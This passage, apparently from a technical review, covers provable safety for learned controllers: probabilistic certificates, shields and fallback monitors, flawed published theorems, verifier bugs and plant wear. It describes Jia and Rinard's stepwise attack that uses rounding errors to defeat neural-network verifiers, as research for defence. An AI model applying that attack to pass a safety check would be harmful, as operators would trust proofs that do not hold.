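The best starting state is therefore either perfectly safe or certain to fail eventually; its chance of lasting for ever cannot be, say, 90%. With the tank's original policy and power limit, a small increase in the disturbance range is enough to make eventual failure certain. If disturbances range between −0.37 and 0.37, the interval [−1.25, 1.25] is invariant. If they range between −0.38 and 0.38, a constant disturbance of 0.38 raises the temperature by at least 0.005 at every step, from any safe start, until the tank is unsafe. No invariant set therefore exists, and failure is certain from every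 start. In practice the two tanks would behave almost identically, because failure from near the target takes dozens of steps in which most disturbances are large and push the same way.

A state outside the invariant set can have a probability of staying safe forever that is strictly between zero and one. With the original disturbances between −0.2 and 0.2, the interval [−3, 3] is invariant, so a tank that starts at 3.01 stays safe forever if it returns to this interval before becoming unsafe. While x is above 3, its distance from the limit, z = 5 − x, changes according to z′ = 1.1z − d. The tank can become unsafe only if the sum d₁/1.1 + d₂/1.1² + … reaches the initial distance of 1.99. If disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed over their range, applying Ville's inequality to an exponential function of this sum gives a probability of at most e^(−1.99²/0.127), or about 3 in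 100 trillion. The worst-case proof excludes this starting state, although under these assumptions the risk is lower than almost any machine requires.

Wu, Ong and Xue use the same two stages when the disturbance distribution is unknown but can be sampled. Their algorithm first computes a robust invariant set, which requires the limits on disturbances but not their probabilities. It then searches for a function h that is zero or negative at unsafe states and grows by a factor γ > 1 at every step outside the invariant set. Since h cannot exceed some maximum H outside that set, a run that starts with h ≥ β > 0 must enter it within K = ⌊log(H/β)/log γ⌋ + 1 steps.

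The algorithm checks this growth at all relevant states, but only for M sampled disturbances. If h has m adjustable coefficients and

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then, with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance preserves the growth with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance of staying safe for ever is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, because risk arises only in the K steps before the system enters the invariant set. With ε = 3%, δ = 0.1% and 15 coefficients, the algorithm needs about 1,500 samples.

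In one example with two state variables, the invariant set covered 10% of the safe set, while the states with at least an 80% guaranteed chance of staying safe covered 43%. In an example with six variables, they covered 6.5% and 19%. An 80% chance is far too low for most dangerous machines, and raising it takes many more samples. Limiting the risk to one in a million when K is 5 requires an ε of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and more than 200 million samples. The need for so many samples also makes testing slow, although here the resulting guarantee has no time limit. The examples also use polynomial equations, which exclude ordinary neural-network policies.

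### Learning a policy together with its certificate

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train two neural networks, a policy and a certificate that gives each state a score. The goal is to reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one, with probability at least p. The score must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states. Outside the target, wherever the score is at most 1/(1 − p), it must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step. For p = 90%, unsafe states score at least 10, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the score ever reaches 10 to 10%. The average fall ensures that the other runs reach the target.

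PPO first trains the policy. Like the algorithm of Lechner and colleagues, this one then learns from counterexamples, but it adjusts the policy network as well as the certificate network. Its verifier checks a grid of states, with a safety margin that covers the states between grid points. In a test with three deliberately undertrained policies, the algorithm certified none of them when it had to leave them unchanged. When it could adjust the policies too, it obtained guarantees of 96.7% and 80.9% for two of them, but still failed on the third, for an inverted pendulum.

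In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) extend joint training to systems that change continuously in time. They divide the state space into cells and calculate how badly the certificate could violate its conditions anywhere in each cell. Training minimises the total of these violations, and a total of zero is itself proof that the certificate meets its conditions in every cell. They required a probability of 95% for each system.

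| Task | Method | Proved chance of reaching the target safely | Computing time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Linear system | Žikelić and colleagues | 93.3% | Up to 3 h |
| Inverted pendulum | Žikelić and colleagues | 92.1% | Up to 3 h |
| Avoiding two obstacles | Žikelić and colleagues | 90.4% | Up to 3 h |
| Inverted pendulum | Kong and colleagues | 95% | 5 min |
| Random growth process, 2 variables | Kong and colleagues | 95% | 6 min |
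| Chaotic Lorenz system, 3 variables | Kong and colleagues | 95% | 3.9 h |
| Tilt-rotor aircraft, 3 variables | Kong and colleagues | 95% | 22.8 h |

All of Kong and colleagues' simulated runs reached the target safely, so the true probabilities of success may be much higher than the proven bounds. But a proof that allows a 5% chance of failure would not satisfy the operator of a dangerous machine.

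These guarantees also end when the system reaches its target, which suits an aircraft changing from hovering to forward flight but not a plant that has to stay safe afterwards. For continuous operation, Žikelić and colleagues' method can use an empty target, but the required decrease in the score must then be zero, because a score that cannot be negative cannot keep falling by a set amount forever. None of the tasks in the table tests this case.

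For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check the certificate's conditions only at randomly sampled states. Checking a million samples took about a minute and a half for a system with ten variables. With near certainty, the conditions hold everywhere except in at most 0.013% of the state space. This figure is not a probability of failure, because a closed loop may spend most of its time in a tiny part of its state space. If the conditions fail there, the method guarantees nothing.

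### Published guarantees that do not hold

A mistake in the mathematics can invalidate a guarantee even if the model is perfect. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) includes a theorem that a system stays safe forever with probability one if a function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, has an average rate of change of at least −h. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with Brownian motion, a continuous random movement with no average drift. Let x follow Brownian motion, let the safe states be those with x ≥ 0, and let h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −x throughout the safe set, so the condition holds. But if x starts at 1, it has a 46% chance of being negative after 100 units of time.

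The flawed proof divides time into intervals between successive crossings of a chosen level and proves the claim for each interval in turn. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely many times in any period that follows, however short, so going through the intervals one by one never gets past the first crossing. Five later papers listed by So and colleagues relied on the theorem.

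The corrected condition requires the controller to push the system away from the edge with a force that grows without limit as h approaches zero. Unlimited growth is not always enough. With constant noise, a force proportional to 1/√h still leaves some chance of reaching the edge, whereas a sufficiently strong force proportional to 1/h does not. Real motors and valves have limited power, so they can't meet this condition if the noise stays at full strength near the edge.

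One of Zhi and colleagues' finite-horizon bounds, an exponential alternative to B(x₀) + cT, also appears to be wrong as printed. Suppose a system independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe at each step, and its score is 0 when safe and 1 when unsafe. With one permitted choice of constants, the formula gives at least a 98% chance of staying safe for any number of steps. The true chance over 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The formula limits only the chance of being unsafe at step T alone, rather than at any step up to T. The simpler bounds described earlier do not have this problem.

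### Comparing "1% ever" with "one in a million per hour"

A proof that a system has at most a 1% chance of ever failing cannot be converted into an hourly failure rate, because the whole 1% risk could fall in the first hour. To compare the proof's bound with a rate of one in a million per hour, the upper limit for safety integrity level 2, an operator has to choose a period and calculate the total risk that each allows over it. The last column below uses the weaker score from earlier, which starts at 0.01 and may rise by one in a million every 15 minutes.

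| Period of operation | At most 1% ever | One in a million per hour | 1% plus one in a million per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 1% | 0.0001% | 1.0004% |
| 1 year | 1% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 20 years | 1% | 16% | 71% |

The hourly rate gives a lower limit than the 1% guarantee for periods up to about 14 months, and a higher one after that. For a one-hour flight, the hourly rate's limit is 10,000 times lower.

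The 1% limit also applies to a single run from a permitted starting state. If a plant restarts every month, each restart may carry its own 1% risk, which would raise the limit for a year to about 11%. An operator should therefore count expected restarts as well as years of service.

The 1% limit on the chance of failure can also change during a run. If the score rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the proof guarantees only that the chance of failure from that point on is at most 20%. An operator would want to know when this happens, although by Ville's inequality the chance that a run ever reaches such a score is at most 1 in 20.

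## Safety enforced during operation by monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers can also verify the component that overrides the learned policy instead of the policy itself. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, suggest this for autopilots that would cost too much to verify. A monitor watches the autopilot, and a verified recovery controller takes over when the situation becomes unsafe. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after engineers retrain the policy. However, recovery controllers are built for safety and usually disrupt the task.

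### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for pairing a safety monitor with a fallback controller is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 article by Sha. An unverified high-performance controller runs the plant most of the time. At every step, a decision module checks whether the plant is about to leave the region where a simpler fallback controller can keep it safe. If so, the fallback takes over. Engineers have to prove beforehand that the fallback keeps the plant safe when it starts from any state in that region, and that the module always switches in time.

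This design works for the tank from the earlier example (x′ = 1.1x + u + d, with u at most 0.5 in size and d at most 0.2). Its original policy can serve as the fallback because it keeps x in [−3, 3] forever. A learned policy may then choose any action that keeps 1.1x + u between −2.8 and 2.8, since the next state will be in [−3, 3] whatever the disturbance. Every action is allowed while x is between −2.09 and 2.09. At 2.5 the policy may heat by at most 0.05, and at 3 only full cooling is allowed.

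*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the safe region. Computing it during operation accounts for current conditions and gives the policy more freedom, but strains small processors. A region computed in advance is quick to check but has to be very conservative. As a compromise, the paper measures in advance how each of several fallbacks recovers, then uses those measurements to build the region during operation. In three runs of one configuration, the vehicle stayed within 1 metre of its path. A fallback intervened once per run on average, for at most 1.05 seconds.

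### Shields computed in advance

A shield checks individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear.

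Their algorithm treats this as a game between two players, one who sets the valve and one who chooses the flows and tries to cause a violation. It finds the *winning region*, the states from which the first player can always prevent a violation. The shield permits an action only if every possible result lies in this region, and otherwise substitutes one that meets this condition. For example, it does not let the policy open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres.

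The game for this tank has only 602 states. The game can stay small even for a complicated policy, because it needs only a rough model of the facts that matter for safety. But according to *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), the method requires a finite number of states and actions, and the computation is too large for many systems.

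### Control barrier function filters

For continuous systems, engineers can use a function h that is zero or positive on the set they want to protect. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition that a filter checks at each step:

h(x′) ≥ ρh(x), with ρ between 0 and 1.

The value of h may shrink but can't fall below zero. If the policy's action fails the check, the filter applies the closest action that passes. Engineers must prove beforehand that such an action exists wherever h ≥ 0, which makes h a *control barrier function*.

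Suppose a robot can change its velocity instantly, and h is its distance in metres from an obstacle. In continuous time, one version of the condition limits its approach speed to h metres per second. Two metres away, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. Half a metre away, the filter cuts any faster approach to 0.5 metres per second and leaves sideways motion unchanged. The calculation takes a few arithmetic operations.

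For the car described earlier, h must depend on speed as well as distance, because the distance is still positive when the car is already too close to brake in time. If the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, a suitable h is the gap minus v²/2, where v is the closing speed. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, h is −10. Finding h therefore requires knowing how hard the car can brake.

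### Predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) avoids computing the whole protected region in advance. The engineers supply a backup policy and a set of states in which that policy is safe forever. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the learned policy's action would produce.
2. It simulates the backup policy from that state for up to N steps.
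3. If the simulation safely reaches the invariant set, it accepts the action. Otherwise it applies the backup policy's action.

For a robot among fixed obstacles, the backup policy can be braking, and the invariant set can consist of states in which the robot has stopped. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) explains that this works indefinitely because the shield accepts an action only if the backup policy can recover from the resulting state. The backup policy is therefore always available when the next action fails the check.

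For the tank, engineers might know only that [−1, 1] is invariant. Starting from 2.5, the fallback returns the tank to that interval within 15 steps, even under the worst disturbance. A 15-step prediction is therefore enough to approve 2.5, even though it is well outside the interval they proved safe.

The backup policy can be more sophisticated than braking. A 2026 method by Gerold and Lucia, described in TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering*, uses a fast approximation of a robust predictive controller. It adjusts the safety margin to the current uncertainty, which reduces unnecessary interventions. When the model is learned from data, a shield can accept states from which recovery is very likely, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). Checking this at every training step took up most of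 the training time.

### Why a shield still needs an invariant set

A shield protects a system indefinitely only if a safe fallback exists from every state it allows. Suppose the tank's shield checked only that the next temperature difference was between −5 and 5. It would allow 4.9, from which even full cooling could lead to 5.09. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls a safe state *stuck* if it has no safe action. The paper's guarantee applies only if the shielded system never reaches a stuck state.

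The prediction has to end in an invariant set, as it does in predictive shielding, because a longer prediction does not solve this problem by itself. For example, the tank's fallback passes a 50-step check from 3.01, but under the worst disturbance, within six steps no action passes the same check.

No shield can avoid the need for an invariant set, because the states that a safely shielded plant can reach form one, as they do for any safe system. The winning region in Alshiekh and colleagues' game is also an invariant set. With a shield, engineers can find the set for a simpler controller, such as a short formula or a rule to brake, instead of for a network with thousands of weights.

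This removes the difficulty caused by the network but leaves much of the difficulty caused by the plant. In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) test a safety supervisor on a simulated chemical reactor. They assume that an invariant set is already available, and acknowledge that constructing one is not trivial. Constructing one is harder for chemical processes because they are often large, highly nonlinear and tightly interconnected.

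### What interventions cost

Banerjee and colleagues measured how a shield affects performance in simulated driving tasks with moving obstacles. They compared a backup policy that only brakes with a planner that searches for a safe action that also makes progress. The table gives their results for a vehicle that can accelerate in any direction.

| Task | Interventions per episode, braking | Interventions per episode, planner | Reward, braking | Reward, planner |
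|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One rotating gate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating gates | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick rotating gates | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |

Across these tasks and four more with a two-wheeled vehicle, the planner reduced interventions by 76%, from about 90 per episode to 21. (The paper's text gives 124.1 and 24.7, which do not match its table.) Three methods that only penalised safety violations did much worse, with up to 12 violations per episode. They never earned a positive reward in these eight tasks because their policies learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

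At the thick gates, the policy can endlessly head for the opening and be pushed back by the shield. Most vehicles with the braking backup never got past the first gate, even though every run satisfied the safety requirement. In many runs, more training made this worse, because the policy learned to take a more direct path to the goal and met the gate more often.

The planner solved most of this problem but took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened. A controller that acts ten times a second would miss four decisions in that time. The code was unoptimised Python on a single processor core, so a faster version is plausible.

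A filter can also switch rapidly on and off near the edge of the permitted region, making the motion jerky. Most predictive filters change the next action as little as possible, without accounting for later corrections. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, made the filter minimise corrections over several steps. On a small real drone, this reduced the switching by more than a factor of four.

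Smoother corrections do not guarantee progress. *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes that research on shields added after training has largely neglected requirements that something good must eventually happen. A series of safe manoeuvres can still make a mission impossible, for instance by using up the budget before the vehicle reaches its checkpoints. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether each high-level command leaves the mission feasible.

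Clement and colleagues used their certificate for a model racing car in a filter of this general kind. The filter checked whether the next state would remain in the certified set and, if not, switched to a conventional steering controller as a backup. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the ordinary controller alone crashed every time and the backup alone crashed four times. With the filter, the car never crashed, and the filter overruled the ordinary controller 58% of the time on average. They then ran a real one-tenth-scale car around six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

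The backup controller crashed, though it would have kept the car safe from any certified state if the simulation had met the proof's assumptions. The certified model assumed a corridor of constant width, while the simulation included changing corridors, sensing errors and a steering delay. The filter also braked when the predicted state was outside the certified set. The filter's success therefore seems to depend partly on braking and the ordinary controller's planned path, not on the proof alone. Five runs without a crash are also consistent with a crash probability as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

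### Training with a filter and then removing it

Filters reduce performance and take computing time, so some researchers try to train policies that can work without them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it. Yang, Werner and colleagues measured this in a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random test environments, comparing policies trained with a filter, with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, or with both.

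| Training method | Reached the goal with the filter | Reached the goal without the filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. Adding the penalty fixed most of this, but the penalty alone worked almost as well, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage when the simulated motion included random errors, with 91.7% success against 87.6% for the penalty alone.

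They also trained a humanoid robot to avoid obstacles and climb stairs with the combined method. Without a filter, the real robot steered around obstacles even when the commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high. However, the safety theorem covers a controller that satisfies the filter's condition at every state, and nobody has proved that the trained policy does so without the filter.

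### Learning within a certified family

A policy can remain provably safe without a filter if every action available to it is safe. For the tank, the controllers u = −0.3x, u = −0.4x and u = −0.5x all keep [−1, 1] invariant, so a learned policy can switch among them in any order and the state will never leave that interval.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, apply this idea to a simulated drone with four rotors. They describe its tracking error with a vector z of 14 numbers and construct 81 controllers that share one certificate,

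V(z) = zᵀPz,

where P is a fixed matrix. The protected set consists of all errors with V(z) ≤ ρ, for a suitable limit ρ. At its edge, none of the 81 controllers lets V increase, so the error remains in the set however the policy switches among them. The guarantee covers random choices during training as well. It is not enough for each controller to be stable by itself, because different controllers may need different certificates. Tsai and colleagues built another library of 81 individually stable controllers and found no shared certificate of this form for it.

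Under normal conditions, the learned policy reduced the hovering error by 18% compared with one fixed controller from the certified library. A modest gain is unsurprising because the policy can only select controllers from that library. The proof holds only if the model is exact and the motors never reach their limits, and it guarantees only that the tracking error stays within set bounds.

Outside those assumptions, the researchers relied on tests. With a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, the policy with certified controllers was safe in all 200 runs, while the policy with the other library was safe in 2%. At 100 milliseconds, every policy failed. The comparison at 60 milliseconds does not isolate the benefit of the certificate, because the other library covered a wider range of settings, including more aggressive ones that generally perform worse under delay.

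### Tests on aircraft and fusion devices

Engineers have used run-time assurance with neural networks on real aircraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), drones stood in for spacecraft and a safety filter checked the learned controller. Cofer and colleagues flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance, in work cited by *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Such flights can show that the monitor and fallback work together on real hardware, but not that failures are very rare.

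*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes PACMAN, a framework for running learned models on DIII-D, an experimental fusion device in San Diego that confines hot plasma with magnets. In one of the paper's five experiments with PACMAN, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator set the power of the particle beams and microwaves that heat the plasma. The policy's neural network took 0.8 milliseconds to choose its actions, well within its 50-millisecond control cycle.

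PACMAN checks the measurements for errors before the models use them. If an essential measurement is missing, the affected controller issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. Finally, it limits each command to a fixed range.

These checks protect equipment from bad commands, but they do not predict whether a permitted command will lead to an unsafe plasma. There is also no proof that the plasma stays safe when PACMAN sends no command. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest a controlled shutdown as a future default. Human operators are too slow to provide the fallback. Rothstein told gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, that a focused operator responds in seconds, whereas PACMAN typically runs every 20 milliseconds.

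An experiment on such a device ends within minutes, so it does not need a guarantee for unlimited time. The ENEOS distillation column runs much longer, and it also relies on rule-based limits and interlocks.

### When to prove the policy as well

Relying on a verified shield makes the most sense when the plant can quickly reach a safe state and stay there with little disruption, as with a warehouse robot that can stop. Its engineers can retrain the policy as often as they like without repeating the shield's proof. If the shield rarely intervenes, a separate proof of the policy would add little to safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time enforcement particularly where engineers cannot completely verify a realistic system, which is still usually the case.

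The case weakens when the fallback is much less capable than the policy. Suppose the tank's fallback had to use emergency equipment with half the normal power. The largest interval it could protect would shrink from [−3, 3] to [−0.5, 0.5]. A shield based on this fallback would have to confine the policy to the smaller interval, even if the policy could safely use the larger one. Proving the policy itself safe on the larger interval would remove that restriction.

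Proving the policy safe is also worthwhile when interventions are expensive or the system cannot easily stop. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a chemical plant cannot shut down at every doubtful action. Proving a shield safe does not limit how often it will intervene. If engineers can prove that the policy keeps the system within the shield's permitted states without help, they know that the shield will never have to act as long as the model of the system is accurate. If they cannot prove this, I think they should at least measure how often the shield intervenes over long runs and check that the system still does its job when the shield intervenes.

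## What a proof leaves out and when it stops being valid

An accurate model is only one of the things a safety proof depends on. When engineers prove a policy safe for unlimited time, they show that the closed loop never becomes unsafe, provided that:

- the model allows for everything the plant can do;
- disturbances and sensor errors stay within their limits;
- the unsafe set includes every hazard that matters;
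- the controller's computer calculates the same actions as the network in the proof;
- the verifier, the software that carried out the proof, has no bug that affected the result.

Some of these conditions may be false from the start, and others become false as parts wear or the surroundings change. The proof is then still mathematically correct, but it no longer describes the plant, and nothing in it shows when that happened.

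### Models, disturbances and sensors

Clement and colleagues' racing-car tests showed that a certified controller can crash when its model leaves something out. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest a simple way to allow for such errors. If engineers prove a policy safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy is safe in the real plant with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is the same as for a constant risk of failure, so the guarantee weakens with time in the same way. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, because a plant can depart from its model without failing.

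However, many model errors persist instead of occurring at random. If engineers underestimate how fast a tank gains heat, their model is wrong at every step. A better remedy is to prove safety for a range of models. As Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. In the tank example (x′ = 1.1x + u + d, with u = −0.4x and d at most 0.2 in size), the interval [−1, 1] stays invariant if the growth factor is anywhere between 1 and 1.2, even if it varies from step to step.

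Disturbance limits need similar care because a slight increase in the disturbance can leave no invariant interval, as in the tank example. A controller can also change the disturbances it faces. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them. Limits based on traffic records from before the cars arrived would then be too low.

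A faulty sensor can mislead both the policy and its operators. Suppose the tank's thermometer reads 1 degree too high. The policy cools too much, and the equation becomes x′ = 0.7x − 0.4 + d. Without disturbances, the tank settles 1.33 degrees below its target, outside the certified interval, while the thermometer shows only 0.33 degrees below. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the worst disturbances can push the tank below −3, where even full heating can't offset them. The thermometer still shows −3 when the tank becomes unsafe at −5.

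Engineers can include sensor errors in a proof if they know how large the errors can get, but this makes the proof much harder, as Bacci and colleagues found with cruise control.

### Hazards outside the unsafe set

Some of the proofs described earlier leave out an obvious hazard, such as the cart rolling away in pole balancing. Anyone who reads the requirement carefully can find gaps like these. It is harder to foresee a hazard that does not exist yet, such as a new obstacle on a robot's route.

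Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety requirements as routine in automated controller design, and note that a requirement for the whole system can be easier to write than one for each part. For example, engineers can state precisely that a car must not hit anyone, although nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image. But a proof that the car meets this requirement needs a model of how often and how badly its vision can fail.

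### Rounding errors in the deployed controller

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can use a computer's rounding errors to defeat a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. They worked with image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier that tries to prove that no small change to a given image's pixels alters its classification.

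Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove it robust, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the image closest to a wrong classification.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, until rounding errors tip the classification.

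Jia and Rinard constructed such images for several versions of the same calculation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The versions round differently, so each needs its own images. A proof can therefore hold on one processor and fail on another, or fail after a software update that was not meant to affect the results. Jia and Rinard also showed that an attacker who can choose the network's weights can fool a second verifier, CROWN. This would matter to a plant operator buying a controller from an untrusted supplier.

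I think rounding is a much smaller danger for an ordinary controller than a wrong model. The attack needs an input that passes the proof with almost no margin, and the tank's interval [−1, 1] has a margin of 0.1. Engineers still need to calculate how large the rounding errors can get and require a larger margin. Jia and Rinard warn that guessed adjustments do not solve the problem.

They also recommend quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. Similarly, each policy that Kresse and colleagues repaired is a circuit of small lookup tables with an exact Boolean description, so engineers can install exactly the policy they verified. The hardware can still fail, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

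### Errors in verifiers

In the 2026 verification contest, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results for eight of 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results, and Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955. The counts also include missing counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false proof.

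A contest can also miss false proofs. If a tool wrongly reports that a network is safe, the organisers can usually show this only if another tool finds a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by planting the counterexamples themselves, so any verifier that reports one of these cases as safe must be wrong. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but classify the inputs around them correctly, and kept 206 planted errors that powerful searches could not find.

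Three of the four verifiers tested made false claims: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two made the same mistake because they relied on the same software library, which wrongly assumed that two settings of an averaging layer were always equal. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although the 2024 version made no false claims on the networks it supported.

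None of the four tools made a false claim about the plain fully connected networks in the test, which are the most similar to the small policies described here. This is reassuring, but the test included only four such networks.

As another protection, the verifier can write out its proof for a separate program to check. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it far more easily than a full verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope to make these proofs compulsory in future contests. A checker would catch a faulty proof, but not a wrong model or a missing hazard.

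### When the plant wears

Suppose the equipment that heats and cools the tank wears down and delivers only part of what the policy requests, though it can still reach its full power of 0.5 if the request is large enough. The action was −0.4x when the equipment was new, and it is now −kx, where k is the *gain*. From x = 1, the worst disturbance takes x to 1.1 − k + 0.2, so the interval [−1, 1] stays invariant only while k is at least 0.3.

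At a gain of 0.25, the tank can move from 1 to 1.05, so the original certificate no longer holds, but the tank is still safe. An interval with a radius of 4/3, or about 1.33, is invariant because 0.85 × 4/3 + 0.2 = 4/3.

At a gain of 0.1, the action just cancels the tank's natural growth, and the equation becomes x′ = x + d. Disturbances then add up without limit. Starting from 1, a constant disturbance of 0.2 brings the tank to 5 on step 20 and to an unsafe 5.2 on step 21.

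| Gain k | Is [−1, 1] invariant? | Smallest invariant interval | Worst case from x = 1 |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Yes | [−0.67, 0.67] | Always safe |
| 0.3 | Yes, with no margin | [−1, 1] | Always safe |
| 0.25 | No | [−1.33, 1.33] | Always safe |
| 0.15 | No | None | Unsafe on step 49 |
| 0.1 | No | None | Unsafe on step 21 |

No interval is invariant once the gain falls below one sixth. If the gain fell by 0.01 a year, the original certificate would fail after ten years, but the tank could not become unsafe until after 23 years. An operator who tracked the gain would have 13 years to replace the equipment or prove that a larger interval is invariant.

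A certificate based on the interval [−3, 3] would last the full 23 years, because that interval stays invariant until the gain reaches one sixth. But it fails as soon as disturbances exceed 0.2, while [−1, 1] tolerates disturbances of up to 0.3 when the equipment is new. The better choice depends on whether the engineers are more worried about wear or about large disturbances from the weather.

They also need to know what kind of wear to expect. If wear reduced full power in the same proportion as the gain, the tank would have no invariant interval under this policy at a gain of 0.25. A run from 1 could become unsafe on step 45.

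### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor can check whether the plant's behavior is consistent with the model. For the tank, it would calculate e = x′ − 0.7x at each step. If the equipment is new and the model is right, e is the disturbance, and its magnitude is at most 0.2. A larger magnitude shows that an assumption has failed. However, a tank that starts in [−1, 1] stays there as long as the magnitude of e is at most 0.3, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Magnitudes between 0.2 and 0.3 therefore warn the operator while the tank remains in that interval.

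At a gain of 0.1, the worst run from 1 gives e = 0.5 on the first step. This leaves 20 steps before the tank becomes unsafe, enough time for a fallback controller to request more cooling.

The monitor can miss equipment wear and thermometer errors. Wear adds (0.4 − k)x to e, which is almost nothing when the tank is close to its target. If the tank rarely moves far from there, engineers may have to test the equipment deliberately or average over many steps. A thermometer that reads 1 degree too high shifts e by only 0.1, so the monitor raises no alarm as long as disturbances are below 0.1. A second thermometer would reveal the error.

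Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for driverless cars. The monitor checks whether the car is still in the conditions that its model covers, and a backup system takes over if it is not. The backup has a simpler safety requirement, and its proof relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Otherwise, the fault that invalidated the policy's proof could also invalidate the backup's. For example, a backup that needs full cooling power won't work if the cooler has lost half its power.

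A commenter on Ammann's essay argues that such monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair objection to calling a proof a guarantee without stating its conditions, but the monitor is still useful because it checks those conditions.

### Renewing and repairing a proof

After a change, engineers can often reuse part of the old proof. If they retrain the policy, they can first check whether the old invariant set still works for the new weights. If the plant has changed, they have to measure it and update the model before running the same check. They need to search for a new set only if the old one fails. At a gain of 0.25, for example, they would find that [−1, 1] fails and then try a larger set.

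A new obstacle is a more local change. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, draw a box around the obstacle with some extra space and keep the original policy and certificate everywhere outside it. Inside the box, they try three repairs in order of increasing effort:

1. Keep the policy and recalculate only the last layer of the certificate network, which requires solving a linear program.
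2. Adjust the policy together with that last layer.
3. Retrain both networks, but only for the states inside the box.

They then check every way the system could enter or leave the box, because two certificates that are valid separately may be incompatible at its edge.

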